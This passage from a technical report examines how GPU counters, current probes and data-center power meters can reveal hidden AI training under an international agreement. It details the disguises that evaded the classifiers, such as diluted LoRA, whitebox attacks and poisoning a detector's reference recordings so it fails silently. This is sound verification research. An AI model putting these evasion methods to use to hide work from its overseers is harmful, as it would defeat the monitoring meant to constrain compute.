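Labels showing what each job was for are also scarce. The Shanghai researchers sorted jobs by the department that ran them and by details such as job names. Outsiders can't do even that for PAI, because Alibaba obscured the names of users and jobs to protect privacy (*Can We Recycle Our Old Models?*, 2025). Names are very informative when nobody has a reason to lie. Hu and colleagues used details such as a job's name, its user and the number of GPUs requested to predict how much GPU time it would need, and scheduling by these predictions cut average completion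 times by up to a factor of 6.5. But an operator hiding a training run could name it "evaluation".

Public traces of legitimate work are useful for measuring false alarms because they include the crashes, idle reservations and unusual jobs sharing the same hardware that laboratory tests leave out. They can't be used to measure the detection rate for disguised training because, as far as anyone knows, they contain none. Rahman and Tajdari had to create their own evasive jobs to test a classifier.

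## Classifying work from a chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari made those evasive jobs to test whether a chip's counters can reveal training that someone is trying to hide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty would depend on such a tool, published their study in June 2026. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and graphics rendering on nine NVIDIA GPU models, and fitted a classifier to the recordings. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to fool the classifier and refitted it in response.

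### From readings to features

Six of the nine GPU models are data-center chips, from the A100 to the newer B200, and three are consumer chips, including one from a laptop. A program read nine NVML counters about once a second. In the main test, Rahman and Tajdari cut each recording into 30-second windows, starting a new one every 15 seconds. This gave them 26,496 windows of about 270 readings each.

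They reduced each window to 166 features. Of these, 117 are statistics such as the average, spread and extremes of each counter. Another 15 measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a series of readings matches a copy of itself shifted by a fixed time. If a training step takes five seconds, power readings taken five seconds apart tend to be alike, so the autocorrelation at five seconds is high. Requests that reach an inference server at random times produce no such regularity. The remaining features include the ratio of power to utilization, the growth of memory use, and the share of time the chip spent idle.

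The counters give only coarse measurements. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines memory utilization as the percentage of time in which the chip was reading or writing its memory, so it doesn't measure how full the memory is or how fast data moves. Power readings depend on the chip and its driver. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested 70 GPUs and found that the readings were off by roughly 5%. It also found that the H100's normal power figure is an average over the past second, while the A100's covers only the past 25 milliseconds. Once-a-second readings therefore tend to miss the dip in power during the optimizer update, because an H100 averages it with the rest of the second and an A100's reading covers only a fortieth of the time.

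Taking one reading a second also distorts fast rhythms. If power rises and falls every 0.8 seconds, brief readings taken a second apart show a false cycle of four seconds. A classifier can still use that cycle as a sign of regular work, but a small change in step time would change the cycle's apparent length. A step of 0.9 seconds would appear as a nine-second cycle.

### Two random forests

To grow a decision tree, the fitting program finds the yes-or-no test that best separates all the labeled windows by class. The test might be "Does power vary by more than 10% around its average?" The program then splits each of the two resulting groups with another test, and continues until each group contains a single class or is too small to split. A single tree grown this way tends to fit its examples too closely.

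A random forest reduces this problem by growing many different trees, 400 in this case. Each tree gets its own random sample of the windows, and at every split the program can choose from only a random subset of the features, about a dozen of the 166. The trees then make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out in the vote. If each tree's score has variance σ² and the scores of any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of *B* trees has variance

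ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*B*.

With 400 trees, the second term is tiny, so the remainder depends on how alike the trees are. Restricting the choice of features makes them less alike.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried logistic regression, which adds up the features with a fixed weight for each. It was right 89.8% of the time, about eight percentage points less than the forest, which suggests that combinations of features matter. For example, steady power might point to training only when memory use has also leveled off. XGBoost, another method based on trees, came within a tenth of a percentage point of the forest.

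The version meant for real use has two forests. The first uses every feature to classify work as AI or non-AI, and the second classifies AI work as training or inference. This avoids an error that a single forest choosing among all three labels could make when it can't clearly separate training from inference. For example, if it gave training 33%, inference 31% and non-AI work 36%, it would choose non-AI, even though the two AI labels total 64%.

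The forest that separates training from inference uses the shape and rhythm of the readings, not absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed. A draw of 500 watts is about 70% of an H100's rating but only half of a B200's, so a wattage rule learned on one chip could fail on the other. Memory levels are also misleading, because they mostly reflect the size of the model. Leaving the levels out also prevents an operator from disguising training just by holding a chip's power at a level typical of inference.

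The forest that detects AI work still uses levels, because high memory use and sustained power help distinguish AI from other computing. An operator could exploit this by making training resemble cryptocurrency mining, since work that this forest labels "non-AI" never reaches the other forest.

### Accuracy on familiar work and new chips

Across all recordings, including the disguised ones, the classifier was 98.2% accurate. It detected 98.9% of training and raised false alarms on 3.06% of other work. In each test, Rahman and Tajdari used runs they had not fitted the classifier on, but they had usually fitted it on other runs of the same kind.

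Those three percentages imply that roughly two-thirds of the recordings were training, a far larger share than a verifier would expect under a training ban. If 10,000 chips were all doing permitted work, a false-alarm rate of 3.06% would flag about 306 of them in any half-minute window, so a verifier would have to combine many windows before sending an inspector.

Window length had little effect on accuracy, which was 98.15% with five-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows from 15 seconds to two minutes. A five-second window contains only about five readings per counter, too few to measure a pattern that repeats every ten or twenty seconds. Much of the classifier's accuracy must therefore come from simpler features, such as how much the readings vary. Short windows let a verifier raise an alarm sooner and make it harder to hide training in brief bursts.

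The classifier also worked well on GPU models it had not been fitted to. Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to undisguised work on eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 99.8% on the B200 and 100% on the other eight. The classifier worked less well when they fitted it to a single GPU model, especially when they fitted it to a consumer chip and tested it on a data-center chip. They conclude that a regulator with recordings from a variety of GPUs could build one classifier and use it at any site.

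The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. A new site brings new software and new models as well as new chips, whereas the left-out GPU presumably ran much the same programs as the others. When Rahman and Tajdari instead left out a whole undisguised workload, average accuracy was still high, at 97.6%, but they used an early version of the classifier that they had not yet fitted to any disguised training.

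Fitting a classifier to disguised training can make it flag more honest work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested two published forests that Gargiulo and Kulp had built with the same two-stage design, but with electric current in place of counters. The forest fitted to disguised training labeled every window of ordinary prompt processing as training. The one fitted only to honest work flagged 2.4% of those windows but entirely missed one kind of hidden training. Kimpson used a single small model, and counters may generalize better than current, but a verifier should still test any classifier on a site's permitted work before relying on its alarms.

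### Five rounds of disguise

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari introduced new ways to disguise training, measured how many got past the existing classifier, and then refitted it with examples of them. In later rounds they also added features, such as cumulative energy use and the time memory takes to level off. Over the five rounds they tested 20 families of disguise, some with several variants. The table gives the share of disguised training the classifier detected.

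| Round | Broad type of disguise | Existing classifier | Refitted without the tested disguise | Refitted with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other software | 20–95% | 80–100% | 100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% | 100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining several methods | 83–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
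| 4, several GPUs | Coordinating the disguise across GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% | 100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% | 100% |

The classifier detected 100% of training under each disguise once it had been fitted to examples of that disguise. This test was probably easier than the main one, which included the same disguises and in which the classifier missed 1.1% of training. For example, the classifier may have been scored on runs used to fit it. It is safer to conclude only that a known disguise gives an operator little protection.

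Results for unseen disguises are more informative, but they depend on how unfamiliar the disguise is. For the column "Refitted without the tested disguise", Rahman and Tajdari left out one family of disguises and fitted the classifier to the others from that round and earlier ones, so it had often learned from disguises very similar to the one being tested. An operator who invented a new type of disguise would face the existing classifier, which did much worse in several rounds. In Round 3, for example, it detected about half of the training disguised as inference.

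The classifier detected 95.2% of unseen disguised training, averaged over families, when the adversary didn't know how it worked, and 92.2% with the two Round 5 families included. Gargiulo and Kulp misreport this average as 98.2%, the accuracy from the main test, where the classifier had seen other examples of each disguise.

Even the correct averages overstate the classifier's performance, because an operator would choose the disguise that works best, not one at random. Among the families of disguise that used no inside knowledge, the most successful kept the chip's utilization low, and the classifier detected it 59.1% of the time. That test came in Round 1, when the classifier had only two other families to learn from, so the final version might do better.

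Training spread over several GPUs was much easier to detect. Rahman and Tajdari tried four families of disguise on servers with eight A100s, H200s or B200s, and the refitted classifier detected at least 99.6% of the training in each. They attribute this to the traffic between GPUs, which follows a different pattern in training than in inference and gives the operator one more thing to hide. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink, which carries most of that traffic. The classifier presumably picks up the pattern indirectly, through its effects on power and utilization. If so, a faster link or better overlap between communication and arithmetic could weaken the signal even when the operator isn't trying to hide anything.

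For Round 5, Rahman and Tajdari gave the adversary the inner workings of the Round 4 classifier. The best attack escaped detection 94% of the time. After they refitted the classifier with other attacks from the same round, it detected 87.4% of full fine-tuning but only 42.6% of diluted LoRA, in which small LoRA updates are scattered through a large amount of inference. Each update leaves only a faint trace, and the surrounding inference dominates every window.

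How serious the 42.6% figure is depends on how the misses are distributed across runs. If the classifier flags about 43% of the windows in every such run and 3% of those in honest jobs, a verifier could tell the two apart by counting alarms over a day. If it flags nearly all windows in some runs and almost none in others, watching for longer won't help detect the others. The published figure is an average over three variants, so it doesn't show which is the case. Diluted LoRA would be a poor way to pretrain a new model, so it is a greater problem for rules that restrict further training of existing models.

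Rahman and Tajdari call an adversary with this much knowledge a "disaster scenario", but *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that such an adversary should be the normal assumption because rival states would both insist on inspecting the classifier.

Four families of disguise kept the CPU busy, and the GPU's counters could not record the extra power this used. In Rahman and Tajdari's check against a smart plug, the rest of the desktop computer used 180 to 230 watts during these disguises, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. A meter on the server's power cable could therefore catch some disguises that evade a classifier limited to the GPU, at least where ordinary jobs make little use of the CPU.

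### Work and hardware outside the test

The tests were far smaller than the training runs that most proposed limits target. No workload used more than eight GPUs, all in one server, and the largest model trained had 70 billion weights. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many servers to remain distinctive because it needs so much communication. That seems likely for ordinary pretraining, but scale could remove some clues, such as the optimizer dip and the power swings.

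All nine chips came from NVIDIA. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and accelerators from AMD and Huawei have different counters, so each would probably need its own recordings and perhaps its own features. An international agreement would need to cover these chips too, since a state could otherwise move its training to chips the classifier doesn't support.

Rahman and Tajdari also built all their disguises in PyTorch, a standard framework for writing AI programs. They did not test an operator who writes custom low-level code to control the GPU's activity more finely. A large AI company or a government could afford to hire such programmers, so the results for unseen disguises are best read as results against a capable but fairly ordinary programmer.

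The gaps in the permitted workloads tested may matter just as much. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they didn't test large data-processing jobs or inference servers with many simultaneous users. Serving many users is the main work an AI company would still do under a ban on new training. The 3.06% false-alarm rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the classifier would flag an ordinary chatbot service.

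Their list of workloads also contains no RL post-training, and it is hard to predict how the classifier would label it. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build other AI agents, an agent's pretraining task kept all four of its GPUs busy most of the time, while its RL task used them in short, frequent bursts. These patterns come from one session per task, and the gaps between bursts may partly reflect how the agent worked. But a classifier that learned to recognize training from steady, repeating steps could easily label such bursts as inference.

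Every result assumes that nobody has falsified the counter readings. The Manifund funding page for Rahman's follow-up project, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, lists a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors and a current probe, all of which measure from outside the chip.

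## Classifying work from the electric current a chip draws

Researchers have gone further with the current probe than with the other sensors on that list. In two 2026 studies, researchers clamped a probe to the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 chip and assumed that the operator controls all the software on the chip but can't touch the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp fitted a classifier to labeled examples of training, inference and other computing. Kimpson fitted a detector to permitted work alone and treated everything else as suspicious.

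### How the probe works

A Rogowski coil is a thin winding of wire on a flexible, non-magnetic core that closes around a power cable like a bracelet. When the current in the cable changes, so does its magnetic field, and this creates a voltage in the coil:

voltage = *M* × rate of change of current,

where *M* depends on the coil's shape. An electronic circuit adds up the voltage over time to recover the changes in the current.

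The coil's main weakness, according to *Current Sensor Integration Issues with Wide-Bandgap Power Converters*, is that it can't detect a steady current. It reads zero whether a chip draws a constant 10 amps or a constant 50. The probe in both studies responds only to changes faster than 34 cycles a second, so it doesn't directly register a training step that repeats once a second. The step is still detectable because a working chip makes the current fluctuate at much higher frequencies, and the strength of those fluctuations differs between phases of the step. Both studies measure that strength over two-millisecond frames and call the result the envelope. The "dip" that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded during the optimizer update is a dip in this envelope.

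Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took nearly ten million readings a second, or about 49 million in a five-second recording. A program that reads NVML once a second would collect five. Reading NVML more often helps only until the program reads as fast as the chip's built-in sensor updates. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's sensor provides new values about ten times a second, and *Part-time Power Measurements* found that an A100's reading changed only every 101 milliseconds. The shortest optimizer updates that Gargiulo and Kulp tried to find lasted about 50 milliseconds, or 1% of a recording. That is about half the time between the sensor's updates, but the probe takes almost half a million readings in it.

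Most of that speed was unnecessary. When Gargiulo and Kulp thinned the recordings to 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. Little of the signal's power was above 20 kilohertz, probably because capacitors and voltage converters between the cable and the chip smooth out anything faster. The share was about 0.4% during inference and the forward and backward passes, and 1.5% during the optimizer update. Recording a 20-kilohertz signal takes about 40,000 readings a second, two per cycle. The phases of training differed most below 200 hertz.

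Sampling at the lower rate would reduce costs because it produces less data. At two bytes a reading, a probe running at full speed would produce about 1.7 terabytes a day for every chip, compared with 6.6 gigabytes at the lowest rate tested.

### Training and inference on one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work. They used 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, and ran each in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training that accumulates gradients over several batches before each update. They made ten recordings of each combination, reloading the model before each one. The other 250 traces came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, random-number generation and an idle chip.

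Their two-stage forest used 30 features, none of which depends on the absolute strength of the signal. Twenty-two describe how the signal's power is spread across frequencies. The other eight describe the signal's envelope, including how regularly it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. The forest was 97% accurate on models left out of the fitting, with a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.955. Labeling every trace "training" would have been 55% accurate.

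The 97% may depend on the choice of features. Kimpson refitted the same kind of forest to these traces with 25 features and 200,000 readings a second and got 90.8%, although Gargiulo and Kulp had got 94.9% with slightly fewer readings a second.

The optimizer update distinguishes training from inference, because the forward and backward passes resemble inference. During the update, the chip mostly moves data, and the fluctuations in its current weaken and shift toward lower frequencies, a pattern that did not appear in the inference recordings.

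That may be partly because of how Gargiulo and Kulp defined inference. Their inference traces contain only prompt-style forward passes, run at the same batch size as training, which makes the comparison strict because a model's two recordings differ only in the task. But the traces don't include decode, the stage in which a model writes its answer, and decode, like the optimizer update, spends most of its time moving data. They also made sure that every training trace contained at least one complete update, which a five-second recording of a run with long steps often would not.

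### Finding a hidden update

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways and recorded 680 more traces. They split the optimizer update into pieces with inference between them, throttled the training, diluted it with decoy inference, and diluted LoRA training in the same way. All four methods slowed training, by 28 to 69% in the models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures. The table shows how much of the disguised training the classifier detected. Each range is a 95% interval for the average over the 17 models.

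| Disguise | Fitted to undisguised work only | Fitted to the other three disguises as well | Fitted to all four, tested on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update in pieces | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Diluted LoRA, with added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The classifier did worse on a new disguise than on a new model. Diluted LoRA was again the hardest disguise to detect, because an update that takes up 1% of the recording barely changes features calculated over all five seconds.

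The added rule looks for the update itself. It measures the envelope in half-millisecond frames and calculates

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the envelope ÷ median of the envelope).

If the envelope is usually at 100 and falls to 32 during an update, the depth is 0.68, which was about the median for diluted LoRA. During uninterrupted forward and backward passes, the depth is near zero. An idle or throttled chip can also produce a deep dip, so the rule also requires more than half of the signal's power during the dip to be below 10 kilohertz. An idle chip fails this test because its signal is mostly high-frequency noise. When a recording passes both tests, the rule changes its label from "inference" to "training".

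Gargiulo and Kulp set the minimum depth to the smallest value at which the rule relabeled none of the ordinary inference or non-AI recordings, which was between 0.32 and 0.47 depending on the version of the classifier. This choice guaranteed that the rule added no false alarms on those recordings. When they set the minimum depth on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for one version of the classifier and 2.5 for another.

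The improvement from 48–88% to at least 98% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule around the trace that diluted LoRA leaves. The higher figure is therefore for a disguise the verifier already understands. An operator who knew the rule could split the LoRA update into pieces or fill the dip with pointless arithmetic, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test either countermeasure. Meta's power-smoothing program already uses pointless arithmetic to fill such dips, for other reasons.

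### Learning only what the operator declared

In Kimpson's method, the operator declares what a chip will run, and the verifier records the chip doing that work. Anything that later doesn't resemble the recordings raises an alarm, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how an operator will disguise prohibited work. Scher and Thiergart had suggested this approach, but Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tried it with off-chip signals. *ShadowScope* similarly compares a GPU program with a trusted run segment by segment, but it needs the program to emit markers between segments, and a dishonest operator controls the program.

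The chip's declared activity was generating answers with a small language model of 168 million weights, processing prompts with it, or sitting idle. Kimpson recorded 62 runs totaling 23.4 hours, at about 200,000 readings a second. The recordings were continuous, so training could start and stop in the middle of one, as it might in a real data center.

The detector is an isolation forest, which needs no labels. To build each of its 500 trees, the fitting program picks a feature at random, splits the recorded windows at a random value of that feature, and repeats until the windows are separated. A window unlike the others usually ends up alone after a few splits. The score is

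score = 2^(−average number of splits ÷ typical number of splits).

A window that takes the typical number of splits scores 0.5, and a more unusual window scores higher. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at 0.629, the score that 5% of windows exceeded in a separate set of decode and idling recordings. The detector therefore flags a window if it takes less than about two-thirds of the typical number of splits.

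The detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing prohibited training under each of the five disguises Kimpson tried. In time-sharing, training and inference took turns. In co-location, training ran as a second program beside the declared inference and used the capacity it left spare. The other three disguises varied the timing of steps, padded the steps, or lowered the chip's power limit. Kimpson did not try diluted LoRA, the disguise that had caused classifiers the most trouble. It might cause trouble here too, since the isolation forest also summarizes five seconds at a time.

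For continuous monitoring, Kimpson started a new five-second window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. On the test day, 188 episodes of time-shared training, the shortest just over five seconds long, were hidden in declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, a median of 3.0 seconds after the first training step.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm came. The test covered only about 28 minutes of decode. The monitor raised no false alarms in that time, but the true rate on decode could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, the upper end of Kimpson's 95% range. The test day included no declared prompt reading. These figures are too uncertain to show how many alarms a fleet of busy chips would produce.

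### When the reference recordings are wrong

The method requires the verifier to record all the permitted work instead of the forbidden work. If the verifier omits something the operator is allowed to do, the detector treats it as a violation. Kimpson tested this with recordings of decode alone. The monitor still flagged all the co-located training, but it was also in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That many false alarms make the monitor useless, though they also make the failure obvious.

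Kimpson kept the decode-only fit but included idling in the recordings that set the threshold, a small change that an honest verifier could easily make by mistake. The detector scored idling as anomalous, so the threshold rose from 0.569 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so its output gave no sign of the failure.

A dishonest operator can cause the same failure by training while the verifier is recording. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows exceed, so training needs to make up only about 5% of the threshold recordings to raise the threshold into the range of training scores. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of ordinary training to 28 minutes of these recordings, the detector stopped flagging the hardest co-located run. Adding about four minutes of training to the 57 minutes of recordings used to fit the detector made it classify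 full fine-tuning as normal, although it still flagged LoRA.

Verifiers can check for silent failure by running known training and seeing whether the monitor flags it. The monitor with the mismatched recordings flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so this check would have exposed it. But after the 90-second contamination, the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training while missing the co-located run. The verifier therefore needs some examples of disguised training, though only for testing, and they must resemble declared work about as closely as the hidden training would.

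The recordings also go out of date. In a rougher test, Kimpson used about four minutes of decode from one day as the reference, and the test flagged 29% of the decode recorded on other days. Recording over several days helped a lot. But a company that serves dozens of models and keeps updating its software would need far more recording than one small model does, and Kimpson did not test how the amount of recording grows. An inspector would also have to make sure that the operator ran nothing else during each recording session.

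### Classifier or declared-work check

Kimpson compared the two approaches on the hardest co-located run, in which training took about half the chip's time. All the classifiers in the table use Gargiulo and Kulp's two-stage design.

| Detector | What Kimpson fitted it to | Hidden training flagged | Declared decode flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared-work check | Declared work | 100% | 0.6% |
| Classifier with disguises | Declared work, training, other disguises, non-AI work | 100% | 1.5% |
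| Classifier without disguises | Declared work, undisguised training, non-AI work | 100% | 5.3% |
| Classifier from separate recordings | Training, inference and non-AI work recorded separately on the same chip | 0.6% | 0% |

Classifiers did nearly as well as the declared-work check when their examples included the operator's declared work. The classifier without such examples missed almost all the hidden training and flagged every window of prompt reading. Its recordings also differed in other ways, so the missing examples may not be the only cause. The result is consistent with Kimpson's test, in which neither of two forests fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings handled both prompt reading and hidden training. Recording the permitted work on the monitored chip may therefore matter more than choosing between a classifier and the declared-work check.

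A classifier's alarm means that the work looks like training, whereas an alarm from the declared-work check means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a physics simulation. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time the chip ran non-AI work, while the classifier raised no alarm. The declared-work check suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything, but under a simple ban on training, a verifier using it would spend much of its time investigating legal work. The check also flagged a run that computed every update and then discarded it, so neither an alarm nor its timing proves that a model changed.

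A declaration can also help to estimate how much work a chip did, which a power reading alone does badly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

The operator can change how much energy each operation uses by changing the number format, the voltage or the numbers being multiplied, so the same power draw can reflect very different amounts of computing. In the worst case on A100s, a verifier with a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. The figure fell to 5.9% if the verifier could rerun the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions also applied.

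### From one chip to a cluster

Neither probe study put one probe on several GPUs, and the optimizer dip might not be detectable in their combined current. Suppose one probe covers eight chips whose currents fluctuate independently, and one chip performs a LoRA update while the others run inference. A dip of 0.68 on that chip would shrink to about 0.06 in the combined signal, far below the thresholds that Gargiulo and Kulp used. If all eight chips trained together and updated at the same moment, the dip would remain. But in a very large run, each chip's share of the update can take under a millisecond, and the rule's 20-millisecond average would nearly erase the dip.

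The declared-work check would have a different problem, because the verifier might have to record many combinations of activity. Eight chips that can each read prompts, write answers or idle have 45 possible combinations, even ignoring which chip does what. Clamping a probe to every chip would avoid both problems, but it isn't always possible. The H200 in these studies is a card with its own power cable, but the GPUs in many large training servers draw power from a shared circuit board.

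A cluster's total power also falls when its chips pause together to exchange gradients, a signal that a single chip lacks. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that the rhythm of training changed the power draw of one busy A100 by only a few watts out of about 370. They therefore simulated a whole data center, assuming that power drops by about 30% during each exchange. Their detector splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures the strength of each frequency in every frame, and looks for a strong frequency that drifts slowly from one frame to the next. In their simulation, inference has no such steady rhythm.

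With a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs. Two meter readings a second were enough, each averaged over no more than half a second. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the detector still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. A cheap, slow meter on the building might therefore detect a large run that a fast probe on one chip could miss.

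This is still a prediction, because Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against measured power. They searched for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, but Dominion Energy's equipment in Virginia most often recorded swings at 0.2. A verifier could widen the search but would then need longer frames. Servers that only read prompts may also have a regular rhythm. The chip's own power management may produce one too, as it did on an A100, at between 0.31 and 0.45 cycles a second. If the operator smooths the total draw with batteries, the verifier would need a second meter on the batteries or behind them.

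Combining sensors might help, because a disguise that hides a workload from a current probe could still change the chip's heat, sound or radio emissions. Rahman's follow-up project, which Manifund lists as approved, plans to fit six consumer GPUs with the sensors mentioned earlier. The budget allows $150 for the Rogowski coil and $900 for each GPU, so the sensor can be inexpensive. MATS's page on the research program Kulp mentors, *Gabriel Kulp*, describes a data-center GPU with an oscilloscope on its power supply and an electromagnetic probe near the chip, but the program mainly studies how such signals leak secrets. Neither project would reproduce a large cluster. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many GPUs with an external meter, but they don't yet have the hardware.

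## What reinforcement-learning training looks like in hardware

The classifiers described so far learned to recognize training as a short cycle of forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update that repeats throughout the job. RL post-training includes that cycle, but its chips spend most of their time generating text, much as they would for a chatbot's users. A verifier who monitors one chip for a few seconds will therefore usually, and correctly, classify its activity as inference. Evidence of RL has to come from patterns of activity across many chips over minutes or hours.

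### One cycle of RL post-training

Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, report that most open-weight models train with some version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training favors the answers that scored better than the rest of their group. Each rollout gets an "advantage":

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores.

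Suppose the model writes four answers to a math problem and only one is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, every answer was right for 55% of the problems, which means much of the computing was inference that didn't contribute to any update.

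The table breaks the cycle into phases. The power and memory columns are expectations based on what limits each phase.

| Phase | What the chips do | Power | Memory | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | Mostly decode | Moderate, falling as answers finish | Weights and cache | Mostly text, plus traffic among chips that share a model |
| Scoring | Often nothing, because CPUs check the answers | Near idle, unless a model does the scoring | Little change | Answers out, scores back |
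| Computing log-probabilities | Forward passes over finished answers | High | Weights and temporary results | Similar to prompt reading |
| Updating the weights | Forward and backward passes, optimizer update | High, with dips | Weights, gradients and optimizer averages | Gradient exchange among training chips |
| Transferring the weights | Copying | Low | Old and new weights, sometimes both at once | Up to a full copy of the model for each group of generating chips |

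The update depends on log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) explains that generation software and training software can calculate different values from identical weights. Many systems therefore run the finished answers through the model again, which uses a chip in the same way as reading a long prompt. Some methods need more forward passes. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025) describes an RL software library that allows for up to three additional models at this stage, one of which also gets its own weight updates.

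Generation usually takes the longest. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) estimates that a single H100 running a model with 32 billion weights would need about 56 minutes to generate 512 rollouts of 8,000 tokens each, or 3.7 hours at 32,000 tokens each. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) timed each phase of training for models of that size. With answers of up to 16,000 tokens, rollouts took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a math model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, they took over 95%.

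Those shares depend heavily on answer length. Gholipour and colleagues found that rollouts took only 49% of the time in a test with shorter answers, and 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. The share can also change within a run. In one of He and colleagues' runs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 updates. If a verifier recorded the first day of such a run as a reference, the recording might no longer match the run by the end.

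### Power in each phase

*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, NVIDIA, 2026) reports average GPU power in each phase of a job on 32 H100s. It compares the job at the chips' default clock speeds with the same job at lower speeds of 1,650 megahertz for generation and 1,350 for log-probabilities and weight updates. At the lower speeds, every phase used less power and took about as long as before. Power fell most in the log-probability and update phases, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between phases because those two also had the larger cut in clock speed.

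Another test by Sharma and colleagues gives a better idea of how much energy the training phases use. They kept generation at 1,800 megahertz and lowered the clock speed for the training phases from 1,800 to 1,200. The energy saving, compared with default settings, rose from 0.3% to 16.6%, and throughput fell by about 3%. Nearly all the extra saving must have come from the log-probability and update phases, so these phases used at least a sixth of the energy. They probably used much more, since a lower clock speed saves only part of a phase's energy. The answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, so the training phases' share would be smaller in a run with long reasoning.

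These results also give an operator an innocent reason to slow the chips in exactly the phases that look most like training.

### Three ways to arrange the chips

Operators can generate rollouts and train on the same chips or use a separate pool of chips for each. Separate pools can wait for each other at every update or run asynchronously.

| Layout | Readings from one chip | Readings across the cluster |
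|---|---|---|
| Taking turns on the same chips | A long stretch of inference, an idle period, then a burst of training | Chips go idle one after another, then all start training together |
| Separate pools that wait | Inference with long gaps, or training with long gaps | Two groups of chips that are busy at different times |
| Separate pools, asynchronous | Nearly continuous inference, or training with irregular waits | Two groups without a shared rhythm, linked by weight transfers |

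When the phases alternate on the same chips, each chip shows the whole cycle. Hugging Face notes that the software may move the training model's weights off the chip during generation and pause the inference program during training. Memory use and traffic to the server may therefore jump at each switch, and NVML reports both. Chips that finish early also have to wait for the longest answer in the batch. He and colleagues monitored 64 GPUs and found that the first to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase.

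The timing of alarms should be more useful than their number for detecting this layout. In RL, alarms would come in blocks, on all the chips at once, and return at every update. Counting them would work poorly because, if rollouts take 91% of the time, even a perfect classifier would label at most 9% of a chip's windows "training", and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also flagged about 3% of permitted work.

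The utilization plots in *Singularity-Bench* are consistent with this pattern. GPU use was steady in the pretraining session and came in bursts in the RL session. In another session, the AI agent built an inference server, and all four GPUs were again busy for long periods. Steady activity therefore did not distinguish pretraining from inference, but the bursts distinguished RL from both. However, the plots show only how many GPUs were in use.

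When separate pools of chips wait for each other, no single chip performs the whole cycle. A verifier would have to know which chips belong together to notice that one pool works while the other waits. A meter on the whole cluster might miss the alternation, because a rise in one pool's power partly cancels the fall in the other's.

The waiting pool still draws power, and by default it runs near its top clock speed. In the best H100 settings that Sharma and colleagues highlight, lowering clock speeds saved 24 to 28% of the energy in this layout and reduced throughput by at most 1.3%. The comparable saving was about 8% when the phases shared the same chips. Their automatic controller lowers a waiting pool's clock speed to 345 megahertz, compared with a normal peak of 1,980. An operator who adopted it to save electricity would make the gaps much easier to detect from the clock-speed counter.

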